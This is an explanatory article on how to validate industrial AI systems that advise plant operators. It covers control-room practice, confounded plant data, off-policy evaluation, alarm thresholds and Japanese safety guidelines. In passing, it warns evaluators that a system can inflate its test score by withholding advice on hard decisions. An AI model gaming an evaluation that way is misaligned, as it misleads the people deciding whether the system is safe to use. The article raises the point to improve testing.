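# Validating industrial AI that recommends actions to human operators

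## What industrial advisory systems do and how operators use them

An industrial advisory system is software that recommends actions to a plant's operators or warns them of problems. It cannot change the plant itself, so the operators decide what to do. Refineries, chemical works, steelworks, power stations and water plants use such systems. Some suggest a temperature or a flow rate, some flag faults early, and others answer typed questions about equipment such as valves. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that its advice is good enough for the operators of a particular plant to use. This is harder than testing a prediction program on its own, because the outcome also depends on the operator and the surrounding equipment.

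### The control room

A large process plant runs mostly under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels, and the control system compares each measurement with its target value, called the set point. If the steam flow to a column falls below its set point, a controller opens the steam valve further. Large continuous plants do this with a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers around the site with screens in a central room where operators monitor and adjust the process.

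Automatic control copes with ordinary disturbances. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes how a plant falls back on alarms, the operator and, last, safety equipment when a severe disturbance, worn equipment or a failed analyser breaks the control system's assumptions. An alarm signals that a measurement has crossed a limit and that somebody should act. An interlock is an independent automatic mechanism that blocks an unsafe action or shuts equipment down. Alhazmi uses a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a standard test problem. Its interlocks stop the plant if the reactor passes 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C. The alarm limits are lower, so an operator has some time between the first alarm and the shutdown. Much of the advice discussed below aims to lengthen that interval or help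 the operator use it.

Board operators sit at the DCS screens, and outside operators do manual work on the equipment and talk to the control room by radio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes the workload of board operators at an Ohio refinery where a fire killed two workers in September 2022. One board operator typically watched the consoles for five process units and a flare. On the night of the fire there were two board operators, and the regularly scheduled one had less than a month's experience working alone in the control room.

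### Four kinds of advice

The simplest kind is a warning that something is going wrong or soon will. At the SiderPotenza steel plant in Italy, a system named iSteel-Expert monitors an electric arc furnace, which melts metal with an electric current. According to the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *Artificial Intelligence in Steelmaking* (2026), image analysis detects excessive smoke and people near the furnace when nobody is allowed there, while other models search the process data for early signs of abnormal operation. The School, which helped build the system, says it has been validated under real operating conditions but gives no detection rates. *Leveraging AI-powered large language models to improve operational safety and efficiency* (Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use of cameras and language models at an arc furnace.

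A false negative is a problem the system misses, such as a person standing beside the furnace without triggering a warning, and it can lead to a death. A false positive is an unnecessary warning or intervention, such as an alert set off by a shadow. False positives distract the crew, and enough of them may lead the crew to stop looking at the screen.

A diagnosis identifies the cause of something that has already happened. When a gas turbine trips (shuts down to protect itself), an engineer has to trace the shutdown signal back through the control logic, and this step alone can take hours. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant for this task that the equipment maker GE Vernova runs at two gas power plants. Fu and Gabriel replayed an October 2025 trip involving a compressor bleed valve. The assistant traced the shutdown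 signal to a gap between the valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate program then checked the stored measurements, which showed that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved. Identifying the actual cause required these measurements because the control logic showed only the possible causes. The test covered only this event, and Fu and Gabriel do not report whether operators now find causes faster.

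A recommended set point goes further, since it proposes a change. The German company Evonik Oxeno uses a system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. One application is the production of 1-butene, a chemical raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. As Evonik described it in November 2026, engineers first built a physical simulation of the process and checked it against real operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast AI models to reproduce the results. They used simulated scenarios because a plant's own records cover only a fraction of the states it could be in. COMPAS takes in current process data, calculates an efficient way to run the plant within seconds, and shows it on a dashboard. The operator makes the final decision.

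Some systems show the operator evidence for and against several options, as GridOptions does in an electricity grid control room. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the software, compared with recommendations that an operator can only accept or reject.

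The newest kind of advice is an answer from a language model that draws on manuals, maintenance logs and plant records. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes the control-system vendor's own Ovation Virtual Advisor, which takes an operator's question in ordinary language and returns relevant documents, likely causes and troubleshooting steps. The quality of such answers depends heavily on how the model receives the plant's documents. Fu and Gabriel first had a model read a 6,979-page printout of control logic. Its output from single pages looked plausible, but only about half of the connections it extracted across the whole document were correct. They abandoned the approach, consulted controls engineers and learned that the engineering software could export the same logic in structured form. In the version now at the two plants, fixed software retrieves the evidence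 and the language model mainly explains it, though the wording of an explanation can still be wrong when the evidence is right.

### From the sensor to the valve

If software like COMPAS recommends lowering a column's temperature set point by two degrees to save steam, several things have to go right before the change helps.

Advisory systems start from plant measurements, which can be wrong. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an industrial air-drying test plant where the dew-point sensor in the chamber reads high, so the operators do not use it for judgements. The plant's humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5% relative humidity, where it mostly runs. People who work there know about these faults, but a model accounts for them only if somebody has built them in. Readings can also become wrong during an emergency. At Toledo, outside operators trying to empty a drum opened a small bleed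 valve on a level instrument, and the displayed level fell to zero while the drum was still full. Checking the reading against a second instrument that works on a different principle can expose such an error.

The calculation can then go wrong if the simulation behind a model does not match the plant's current state after years of fouling and repairs, or if present conditions lie outside those in the training data. Checking whether the inputs fall within the training range can stop some of these errors before the system produces a number. The display may also present advice about the wrong piece of equipment. In one of the turbine controllers that Fu and Gabriel studied, a single block name occurs in more than 150 places. Their assistant asks the user which one they mean instead of choosing.

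Then the operator checks the recommendation. A good check draws on information the software lacks, such as a pump repair due this afternoon, a change of feed in an hour, or a colleague's remark about an odd noise. The operator may accept the two degrees, try one degree first, or leave the column alone. The check is weak if the operator relies on the same faulty sensor as the model, has only thirty seconds, or tends to go along with the software, which psychologists call automation bias.

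If the operator agrees, they enter the new value in the control system, where a typing error can turn a sound recommendation into a bad instruction. Software limits can catch the worst errors. The air-drying plant restricts automated set-point changes with absolute bounds, a maximum step, caps on the change per hour and in total, and a waiting time between changes. The controller then moves the valve, and alarms and interlocks are the remaining defences. These often come from separate equipment. When Oxeno chose a control system for a new plant in 2001, the supplier, Yokogawa, linked it to a safety system from another manufacturer.

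Interlocks protect only against hazards that someone foresaw and chose to address. Engineers at the Toledo refinery had considered an interlock that would have closed a naphtha valve when a downstream tower was too full. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a design team may have deleted it before it was installed, because the team's hazard study did not include the overflow that later happened. Interlocks also don't respond to recommendations that are merely poor. If the recommended two-degree change pushes the product slightly out of specification or saves no steam, no safety device will act, and the error may show up only in a laboratory result or the monthly energy bill.

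### Where advice ends and control begins

In closed-loop control, software changes the plant without a human decision. An ordinary temperature controller works this way, and so does the language model in Alhazmi's simulated plant, which can change set points, switch on prepared control loops and start approved procedures. A program checks each proposal against fixed limits and, for most actions, in a six-hour simulation. Changes that pass take effect without an operator. By contrast, GE Vernova's assistant has read-only access to the plant's alarm server and data archive, so a wrong answer can do harm only if a person believes it.

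Most language-model tools for process plants are still advisory. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) judges that in control rooms they currently work best as a backup assistant. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating such advice, uses "advisory" more narrowly, for systems that explain, prioritise and suggest checks or escalation. It classes a system that proposes a specific corrective action for human approval as "supervised". Here, both count as advisory because a person makes the decision.

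Some advisory systems come close to automatic control, such as a dashboard with an "accept" button that sends the recommended set point straight to the control system. This is still advisory use because a person decides on each change, but only as long as the control system rejects any change that arrives without the click. Unlike a read-only system, the software has a route to the plant, and testing has to cover that route too. Operators also no longer have to look at the number in order to type it in.

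A system that applies its recommendation after two minutes unless somebody objects is closed-loop control. The operator can stop the change, but it goes ahead without a decision if they are on the radio, busy with another unit, or have not seen the message.

A forecast that seems to leave only one sensible action is harder to classify. Software that predicts a drum will overflow in ten minutes is clearly advisory, because it neither controls the equipment nor recommends an action. In practice, though, the operator's only choice may be whether to believe the forecast, which is a reason to test it as strictly as an explicit recommendation. Deciding which action is sensible also requires a diagnosis, which a forecast alone does not provide. At Toledo, draining the fuel gas drum might have seemed the only response to its high-level alarm, and the board operator told the outside crew to drain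 it as fast as they could. The alternative was to find the source of the liquid and shut it off, but the valve feeding the overflow stayed open until nearly twenty minutes after the fire began.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a platform, shown at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Because one product can do both, validators have to label each function as advisory or automated based on the mode in which the plant runs it, rather than on the product name.

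### Why plants adopt such systems

One reason is the loss of experienced staff. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that many process plants still depend heavily on operators' expertise when something unforeseen happens, and many of those operators are retiring. Honeywell says its platform lets less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a vendor's announcement of September 2026, makes the same argument, and the iSteel-Expert team also hopes to preserve know-how. So far these are sales arguments and hopes. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that operators act as a check on the software, because the newcomers who most need the advice are probably the least able to see when it is wrong.

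Advisory systems are also used to save energy. Operators often run a separation column with a safety margin to keep the product within specification, which uses extra steam. Evonik reports that in the first applications of COMPAS, steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%, with long-term potential savings of 9 to 18%. These are the company's own figures, and a before-and-after difference does not by itself measure the effect of the advice, because steam use can also fall when the feed becomes easier to separate or the plant runs at a steadier rate.

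The third reason is the number of alarms. Under industry guidance, an operator can handle at most about ten alarms in ten minutes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms over nearly twelve hours before the Toledo fire, and AIHA (2024), an occupational health association, cites a peak of 281 in ten minutes. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes signalled high flow from the gas plant into the drum. It might have led the operators to the source of the liquid, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

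Software that picked out that one alarm would have been valuable. But the Board also concluded that standard techniques, such as a short delay before an alarm sounds, would have made the flood of alarms more manageable, and these techniques don't need AI. Vendors' figures for alarm reduction also need careful interpretation. The percentage in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) refers to the volume of alarms. Determining whether the refinery's operators now miss fewer real problems would require counting false negatives before and after the change.

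## What counts as a correct recommendation

Testers who call a recommendation correct can mean four things: that the forecast behind it was accurate, that it matches what a skilled operator would do, that following it gives a better result, or that it keeps the plant within safe limits. A recommendation can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

### Four measures on one column

In an invented example, a distillation column heated by steam at the bottom boils a light solvent out of a heavier product. The column normally uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, and a thermometer partway up reads 110 °C. Each extra tonne per hour raises the reading by 4 °C. Below 105 °C, too much solvent stays in the product and it fails its specification. The site forbids more than 12 tonnes an hour because fast-rising vapour can hold liquid up inside the column and flood it.

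One morning cold feed arrives, which will lower the temperature by 8 °C, to 102 °C, unless somebody adds steam. The skilled operator on shift sets 11 tonnes. The software might have recommended any of these:

| Recommended steam (tonnes/hour) | Temperature it would give | Matches the operator? | Result | Within the steam limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 °C | No | Product fails | Yes |
| 10.8 | 105.2 °C | No | Product passes, least steam | Yes |
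| 11 | 106 °C | Yes | Product passes | Yes |
| 12.5 | 112 °C | No | Product passes, steam wasted | No |

All four could come from software that correctly forecast 102 °C, so forecast accuracy cannot tell them apart.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the recommendation matches what skilled operators decide. It would count only 11 tonnes as correct. It is popular because plants already have the operators' decisions on file. Itokawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *AI-Based Guidance System of Operating Parameters for Municipal Wastewater Treatment*, judged their system by how closely it reproduced skilled operators' settings for air flow and sludge withdrawal, and found an average error below 10% over a year. This is evidence that the system imitated the operators well, but it doesn't show whether their settings were the best ones, and a system that improved on them would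 have scored worse.

Judging a recommendation by its results requires deciding which results to count and for how long. On the cold morning, 10.8 tonnes saves steam but leaves a margin of only 0.2 °C. If the feed gets slightly colder an hour later, the product fails, and the operator's extra steam would have been worth using. The result of following the advice may also differ from the result of giving it to operators, who may ignore it, so it matters which one a test measures. For this reason, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026), a mainly medical paper, separates the recommendation, the human decision and the outcome.

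Safe limits work differently, because good average performance cannot make up for breaking one. Running at 12.5 tonnes might do no harm this morning, and might even be profitable when the plant is short of capacity, but it is still the wrong advice. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every time step, and says process plants typically need the stricter kind.

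Misra and colleagues apply a similar rule in ADMITBench. A recommendation that fails any of five checks, covering matters such as evidence, authority and physical consequences, gets no overall score, so a useful explanation or a large energy saving cannot offset the failure. The plant's profile sets how far ahead the consequence check extends, so the advisory system cannot leave out delayed harm. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" can all be correct answers. If the column's thermometer is suspect, asking for a second reading is better advice than any steam setting. The framework scores the diagnosis separately from the action because software can correctly identify a loss of cooling and then recommend a step that the procedure forbids. Misra and colleagues have not yet measured how often this happens.

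### Why an accurate forecast can give bad advice

Plant records are much better suited to forecasting than to giving advice. A forecast estimates what the temperature will be, given the current readings and how operators usually react to them, whereas advice depends on what the temperature would become if somebody changed the steam.

Suppose the column's records contain two kinds of day. With normal feed, operators run 10 tonnes of steam and the temperature is 110 °C. With cold feed, they run 11 tonnes and it is 106 °C. A model fitted only to steam and temperature will draw a line through these points, on which each extra tonne of steam goes with a temperature 4 °C lower. The model forecasts well on these days, and correctly predicts 106 °C when steam is at 11 tonnes. But suppose somebody uses it on a day with cold feed to find the steam setting that gives 108 °C. It returns 10.5 tonnes.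 The operator cuts the steam to that setting, the temperature falls to 104 °C and the product fails.

The model treats the operators' response to cold as its cause. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here the cold feed, influences both the action and the result. More records of the same kind will not help. Adding the feed temperature to the model helps only if operators sometimes used different amounts of steam on equally cold mornings. If they always set 11 tonnes, the model cannot separate the effects of steam and cold.

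This happens with real columns too. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) describes an example published by MacGregor and colleagues in 1991. Returning more condensed liquid (reflux) to the top of a column makes the top product purer. But in data from a column under automatic control, more reflux went with lower purity, because both the controller and the operators added reflux whenever purity dropped. Siang and colleagues advise checking the records to see whether each control loop was in automatic or manual mode before fitting a model to them.

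Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, calculated the size of the error for a simple mathematical system in which two quantities influence each other. The true effect of the first on the second was +1, but an ordinary regression on operating data gave −0.125. After they added a slow random test signal to the first quantity, the same regression still gave only 0.035. Dividing the second quantity's response to the signal by the first quantity's response gave 0.990. On the column, this would mean raising and lowering the steam by 0.2 tonnes on a schedule unrelated to the temperature. If the temperature follows by 0.8 °C each way, the effect is +4 °C per tonne.

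Control engineers already make deliberate step changes to learn how a process responds, and Siang and colleagues recommend planning such tests with plant staff when the records are too steady to be informative. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the case when it calls randomised trials infeasible in continuous production and concludes that recorded data are the only option. However, step tests can cover only small, safe changes, so they leave out many of the conditions in which advice matters most.

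*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) tested eight methods of finding causes from plant records on 1,190 simulated batch plants. In the configurations that combined several difficulties, the variable most strongly correlated with the target, such as product quality, was a direct cause on only 16% of plants, barely better than the 13% for a random pick. It was often a downstream measurement, which reflects the product but cannot change it. The best method reached only 48%. Operators' reactions on their own changed the results little at the test's time resolution, so a complete reversal like the one on the invented column is a risk to check for but should not be expected everywhere.

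An easier protection is to build known physics into the model, for instance by ruling out any fit in which adding steam lowers the temperature. This guarantees that the estimated effect has the right direction, but not that it has the right size. A model that estimates that each tonne of steam adds 1 °C, when it actually adds 4 °C, will recommend far too much steam.

### The outcome nobody recorded

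Unlike a forecast, which can be checked against the thermometer half an hour later, rejected advice has no recorded result. On the cold morning, the operator set 11 tonnes and the temperature reached 106 °C, so the plant's records will never contain the result of the recommended 10.8 tonnes. The result of the software's choice is missing in all the cases where it and the operator disagreed, and those are the cases that would show whether the software adds anything.

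One response is to generate the missing outcomes with models trained on past records. *ProCause* (2025) does this for business processes, using several models. In tests against a simulator with known answers, averaging three models gave the most accurate evaluations on average. Averaging is useful because nobody can tell from real records which single model is right.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, took the modelling approach with the Frontier supercomputer's cooling plant. They trained a model on ten-minute records from 2023 to predict the power used by cooling and other support equipment, and constrained it so that it could not learn that more coolant flow saves power. Then they replayed the year with slightly warmer coolant or slightly lower flows. With only physical limits applied, the estimated saving was 126.8 megawatt-hours.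 It fell to 82.1 when they capped each interval's saving at the amount by which the plant had used more power than the model predicted. It fell further to 13.4 when they kept only changes that were large enough to matter, stayed within familiar conditions and did not follow one another too quickly.

Even the capped figure is doubtful. Jadhav and Liu add up the excess in intervals when the plant used more power than predicted, and count the other intervals as zero. A perfectly run plant would also show an excess by this method, because any model sometimes predicts too low. If the errors centre on zero, the apparent excess equals half the average absolute error multiplied by the number of hours. With the errors Jadhav and Liu report, that is about 86 megawatt-hours, and they found an excess of 85.2. The supposed waste could therefore be entirely prediction error. They argue that random errors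 largely cancel over a year, but errors can't cancel when the negative ones are counted as zero. They describe the 13.4 figure as order-of-magnitude guidance, and they have not tried the changes on the live plant.

### Estimating the value of advice from records

Another approach uses only results that really occurred. It picks out the occasions when operators happened to do what the software would have recommended, and gives them extra weight to stand in for the occasions when they did something else. This is the inverse-propensity estimate:

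V = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)]·r

V is the estimated average result if operators always followed the advice. The number of recorded decisions is n, and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them. For each decision, x stands for the conditions at the time, a for the action the operator took, and r for the result, scored so that higher is better. π(a|x) is the probability that the software would recommend that action in those conditions. This probability is 1 or 0 if the software always gives the same advice in the same conditions. μ(a|x) is the probability that the operators would take the action in those conditions.

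Suppose the column's records contain ten equally cold mornings, each with a score from 0 to 10 for product quality and steam use. Operators set 11 tonnes on eight of them, scoring 5 each time, and 10.8 tonnes on the other two, scoring 6 and 8. The software always recommends 10.8. The eight mornings at 11 tonnes get a weight of 0/0.8 = 0, and the two at 10.8 get 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is therefore

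V = (1/10) × (5 × 6 + 5 × 8) = 7

The operators' actual average was 5.4, so the advice looks 1.6 points better, but the comparison depends on only two mornings. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 10²/50 = 2, although there are ten records.

The estimate becomes unstable when operators rarely take the recommended action. If they choose 10.8 tonnes on only one cold morning in a hundred, each such morning gets a weight of 100. The same advice can then get very different estimates from a record of a hundred mornings. If the choice occurs once, with a score of 6, V = 6. If it occurs twice, with scores of 6 and 8, V = 14, even though the scale ends at 10. If it never occurs, V = 0.

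The problem gets worse with sequences of decisions. The reinforcement-learning survey gives a version for plants that multiplies the ratios over a whole run. If operators had a 20% chance of taking the recommended action at each of four steps, a run that matches the advice at every step gets a weight of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625.

When operators never took the recommended action, the formula returns zero whether the advice is excellent or dangerous. *DOLCE* (2025) explains that the records then contain no information about that action's results, and that common remedies such as trimming the extreme weights typically change which cases the estimate describes. Such gaps are normal in industry. The survey points out that most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same conditions in the same way, so the records contain no evidence about new advice wherever it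 differs from what the controller did. Human operators vary more, if only because shifts have different habits, but a strict written procedure removes that variation too, so a well-disciplined plant may have the least informative records.

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) notes that choosing the action with the highest predicted value can favour combinations of conditions and actions that are poorly represented in the data. When software searches for the best action this way, a setting that nobody has tried can score well only because no bad result has corrected the prediction.

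In practice μ is also unknown, because operators don't record how likely they were to choose a different action. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured the effect of estimating it, using marketing, health and synthetic data. The inverse-propensity estimate failed in 6.3% of test settings with the true probabilities and in 37 to 63% with estimated ones. A poor estimate of μ could even reverse the warning from the effective sample size, so that riskier cases looked safer. Results may well be worse in plants, since operators act on things that no sensor records. For example, if they chose 10.8 tonnes only when they had heard that warmer feed was coming, the feed would explain the good scores. *SCOPE* (2025) describes the same problem with a bank's past loan decisions.

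Doubly robust estimates performed much better in Li's tests. They start with a model's prediction of what the recommended action would achieve, then correct it using the weighted prediction errors from occasions when operators took that action. If either the model or the estimate of μ is good, the result is usually reasonable. If operators never took the action, there are no prediction errors to use for the correction, so the estimate is only as good as the model. Neither method helps if fouling or new equipment has changed the column since the records were made.

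The most reliable remedy is to collect better records. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats how actions are chosen during data collection as something to design in advance, so that the data cover the advice to be judged later. On the column, operators could choose between 10.8 and 11 tonnes at random, with equal odds, on cold mornings when both are acceptable. Then μ is exactly 0.5, no weight exceeds 2, and unrecorded hunches cannot bias the choice. This is a small live comparison, so it needs the same approvals as any other.

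### What an average score leaves out

Suppose testers do know the right answer for 1,000 decisions on the column. In 980 of them the operator is making ordinary adjustments, and in 20 the column is close to flooding. Two models are each right 90% of the time:

| | Ordinary adjustments (980) | Close to flooding (20) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 880 right | 20 right | 90% |
| Model B | 900 right | 0 right | 90% |

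If an ordinary mistake wastes €20 of steam and a flood costs €30,000, the errors from following Model A's advice throughout cost €2,000, compared with €601,600 for Model B. Model B would also seem better in daily use, since it gets about 92% of ordinary adjustments right and Model A about 90%. Operators could work with Model B for months before encountering the conditions in which it fails.

A report should give results separately for each operating condition, such as start-up, a change of feed or running close to a limit. It should put the number of cases beside each percentage, because "100% correct near flooding" means little if there were only three cases. It should also separate errors by direction and consequence, for example by counting too much steam separately from too little, and false negatives separately from false positives. Results for each condition also show how far an overall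 result is likely to apply elsewhere. In Jadhav and Liu's study, about 98.8% of the capped savings came from periods when one particular cooling loop out of three carried most of the heat, so the annual total gives almost no evidence about the plant when another loop dominates.

Misra and colleagues recommend reporting diagnosis and action separately, along with errors of authority, performance when sensor evidence is poor, and the first check that each rejected recommendation failed. If the software states its confidence, they also recommend reporting whether that confidence is justified. For example, about nine in ten recommendations given with 90% confidence should be right. Cases in which the software withheld advice need to be reported separately, because a system can raise its score by withholding advice on difficult decisions.

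Results based on plant records also need to include the share of recommendations for which operators had rarely or never taken the recommended action in similar conditions. If that share is 40%, the records can support a judgement on at most the other 60%, and any value for the whole set depends on a model's estimates for the 40%.

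## How accurate the system must be

Somebody has to decide how well a system must perform in tests before the plant may use it. This minimum is called the acceptance threshold. At sewage plants, for example, developers have aimed for 80% agreement with skilled operators. The acceptance threshold is different from the decision threshold, which is the estimated probability at which the software issues a warning or recommendation. A pump monitor might warn whenever it estimates the chance of a leak at more than 1%, while the plant accepts the monitor only if it catches at least 90% of leaks in a test.

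Engineers need to set the decision threshold before the acceptance test. Lowering it makes the software catch more leaks but also raise more false alarms, and if they choose it afterwards, they can pick whichever value happened to do best on the test data.

### When the software should warn

In an invented example, the seal on a refinery pump occasionally starts to leak. After a false alarm, an outside operator walks to a sound pump and back, which costs €200. A leak costs €25,000 if nobody catches it early and €5,200 if somebody does, so a miss costs the difference, €19,800. If the probability of a leak is p, staying silent costs p × €19,800 on average, and warning costs (1 − p) × €200. Warning is cheaper when

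p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

For the pump, the threshold is 200 / (200 + 19,800), or 1%, because a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The general rule, from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. A threshold of 50%, a common default in software, is right only if the two errors cost the same.

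Accountants cannot put a monetary cost on a miss that could injure someone. The plant's managers can still say how many needless checks they would accept to avoid one missed leak. An answer of 9 sets the threshold for recommending a check at a 10% probability of a leak, 99 sets it at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. If nobody asks the managers, whoever programs the threshold makes this choice for them.

The formula requires the true probability, but the software has only an estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if leaks occur about 3% of the time when it estimates a 3% chance. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) works out the cost of poor calibration. Suppose the pump monitor estimates 0.5% in hours when the real frequency is 3%. It gives no warning, which costs €594 an hour on average, although warning would have cost €194. The loss of €400 equals the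 sum of the two error costs (€20,000) times the distance between the real frequency and the threshold (2 percentage points). An estimate of 1.5% would also have been wrong, but the monitor would have given a warning, so the error would have cost nothing. Engineers can correct the estimates against plant records or move the threshold to whatever estimate corresponds to a real frequency of 1%.

Calibration only makes the estimates right on average, so they can still be too low for some hours and too high for others. Suppose the monitor gives the same estimate, 0.8%, to 1,000 hours, and eight of them have a leak. The estimate is perfectly calibrated but below the threshold, so the monitor never warns, and the leaks cost €158,400. If all eight leaks happened during the 100 hours of start-up, warning throughout start-up would have cost only €18,400, for 92 false alarms at €200 each. Changing the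 threshold can't single out the start-up hours, because they have the same estimate as the rest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this problem grouping loss and suggest calibrating separately within groups of cases, which takes fewer resources than retraining the model.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose the pump has a leak in one hour out of 1,000. The monitor's sensitivity is 95%, meaning that it warns in 95% of the hours with a leak. Its specificity is also 95%, meaning that it stays silent in 95% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, the results would be:

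| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 4,995 |
| No warning | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings, or about 2%, are true. The system warns in 95% of the hours with a leak and 5% of the hours without one, but hours without a leak are so much more common that they produce far more warnings.

Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on the costs. Without it, the 100 leaks would cost the plant €1.98 million more than if somebody had caught them early. With it, the five missed leaks and 4,995 false alarms cost about €1.1 million, so the plant saves roughly €880,000. Medical statisticians make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives it from the threshold at which acting and not acting have equal expected value:

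Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t), where TP is the number of true warnings, FP the number of false ones, n the number of cases, and t the decision threshold. For the pump it is 0.00045, equivalent to catching about 45 leaks in 100,000 hours with no false alarms. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains that net benefit is positive whenever the share of warnings that are true is above the decision threshold. For the pump, that share is 1.9% and the threshold is 1%, so the monitor has a positive net benefit even though 98% of its warnings are false.

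The calculation assumes that the crew keeps checking every warning and that the cost of each false one stays the same, however many there have been. If the crew starts acting on only one warning in five, the saving drops to a fifth. The monitor produces a little over one warning a day, which one person can handle, but a refinery with 200 such pumps would get about 240 a day. For half of the warnings to be true at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9%.

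A low base rate (the frequency of the problem itself) also distorts other figures that vendors report. Software that never warns about the pump is right in 99.9% of hours, so it has higher accuracy than the monitor. A vendor who tests the monitor on equal numbers of hours with and without leaks will correctly report that 95% of its warnings were true, but on the real pump only 2% would be. Buyers therefore need to know how common the problem was in the test data.

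Interpreting an error rate also requires knowing its denominator. The Petroleum Association of Japan's *セルフ給油所における条件付自動制御装置を使用する監視システムの実装に係る業界ガイドライン* (2026) is an industry guideline for AI that watches customers at self-service filling stations. It defines the safety-related error rate as the number of dangerous acts that the software judges normal, divided by all cases. If one case in 1,000 involves a dangerous act, software that misses every dangerous act has an error rate of 0.1% under this definition, but 100% if the denominator is the number of dangerous acts.

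### Setting the level by the severity of harm

Where a wrong recommendation could hurt someone, an average saving is not enough to justify using the system. Japan's industry, fire and labour ministries have published a procedure for oil and chemical plants, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, second edition, March 2021). This edition is still in use. The Petroleum Association cites it in its 2026 guideline, and *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発* (Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, 2024) adapts it in a draft for nuclear power stations.

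The ministries distinguish three layers of quality. Quality in use is what the whole system, including its operators and other equipment, has to achieve. External quality is what the machine-learning component must deliver for the system to achieve this. Internal quality covers how well the developers chose the data, built and tested the model, and planned its operation and updates. For an early-warning system, the quality in use might be that operators learn of developing faults under all the plant's conditions. The external quality would then be a low false-negative rate, and the internal quality would include having data from all those conditions.

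The procedure also separates risk avoidance (preventing harm from wrong outputs) from performance (usefulness). In the early-warning example, missed faults come under risk avoidance and needless alerts under performance. This division is a little too simple, because needless alerts can lead to missed faults.

For risk avoidance there are four levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. A table sets the level from the worst harm that a wrong output could cause and the part that people play. In simplified form:

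| Worst harm | Software's output takes effect directly | Software judges, a person confirms | Software only informs, a person judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or damage of ¥100 million or more | * | * | * |
| Injury that needs a doctor, or damage of ¥10 million or more | * | * | 0.2 |
| Very minor injury, or damage below ¥10 million | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Very minor injury that the person at risk can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
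| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An asterisk means the table is too simple for the case. The plant must then carry out a full safety assessment or redesign the system.

For software that helps to drain water from a steam pipe, the worst result of a mistake might be a small scald that needs no doctor, which falls in the "very minor injury" row. If the software opens the drain itself, the table shows an asterisk. If it concludes that the drain should open and an operator checks this every time, the level is 0.2. If it only displays the estimated amount of water and the operator decides what to do, the level is 0.1. The lower levels assume that the operator would notice a mistake, and this assumption needs its own evidence.

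Advisory systems can belong in either of the last two columns, and the boundary between them is debatable. In the simplest mode that the Petroleum Association describes, the software reports whether fuelling looks safe, and a member of staff watches the video and presses the approval button. The Association classes this report as information, although it could also be seen as a judgement that a person confirms. The Association puts the possible harm in the row for injuries that need a doctor, where the entry is either a level of 0.2 or an asterisk, depending on the column.

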